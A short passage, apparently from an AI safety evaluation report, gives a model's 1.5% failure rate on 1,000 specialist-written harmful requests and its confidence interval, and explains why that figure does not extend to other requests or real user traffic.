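> The evaluator sent the model 1,000 harmful requests, once each and without a system prompt, and an automatic grader marked 15 of the answers (1.5%) as failures. Six specialists wrote the requests to cover ten policy areas equally, without trying any on a model first. The 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run failure rate on these same requests is 0.9% to 2.5%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in the answers and their grading. The requests are not a random sample, so the evaluator gives no margin of error for other harmful requests or for user traffic, where the failure rate could be several times higher or lower. Nobody has repeated the test with requests from other writers.
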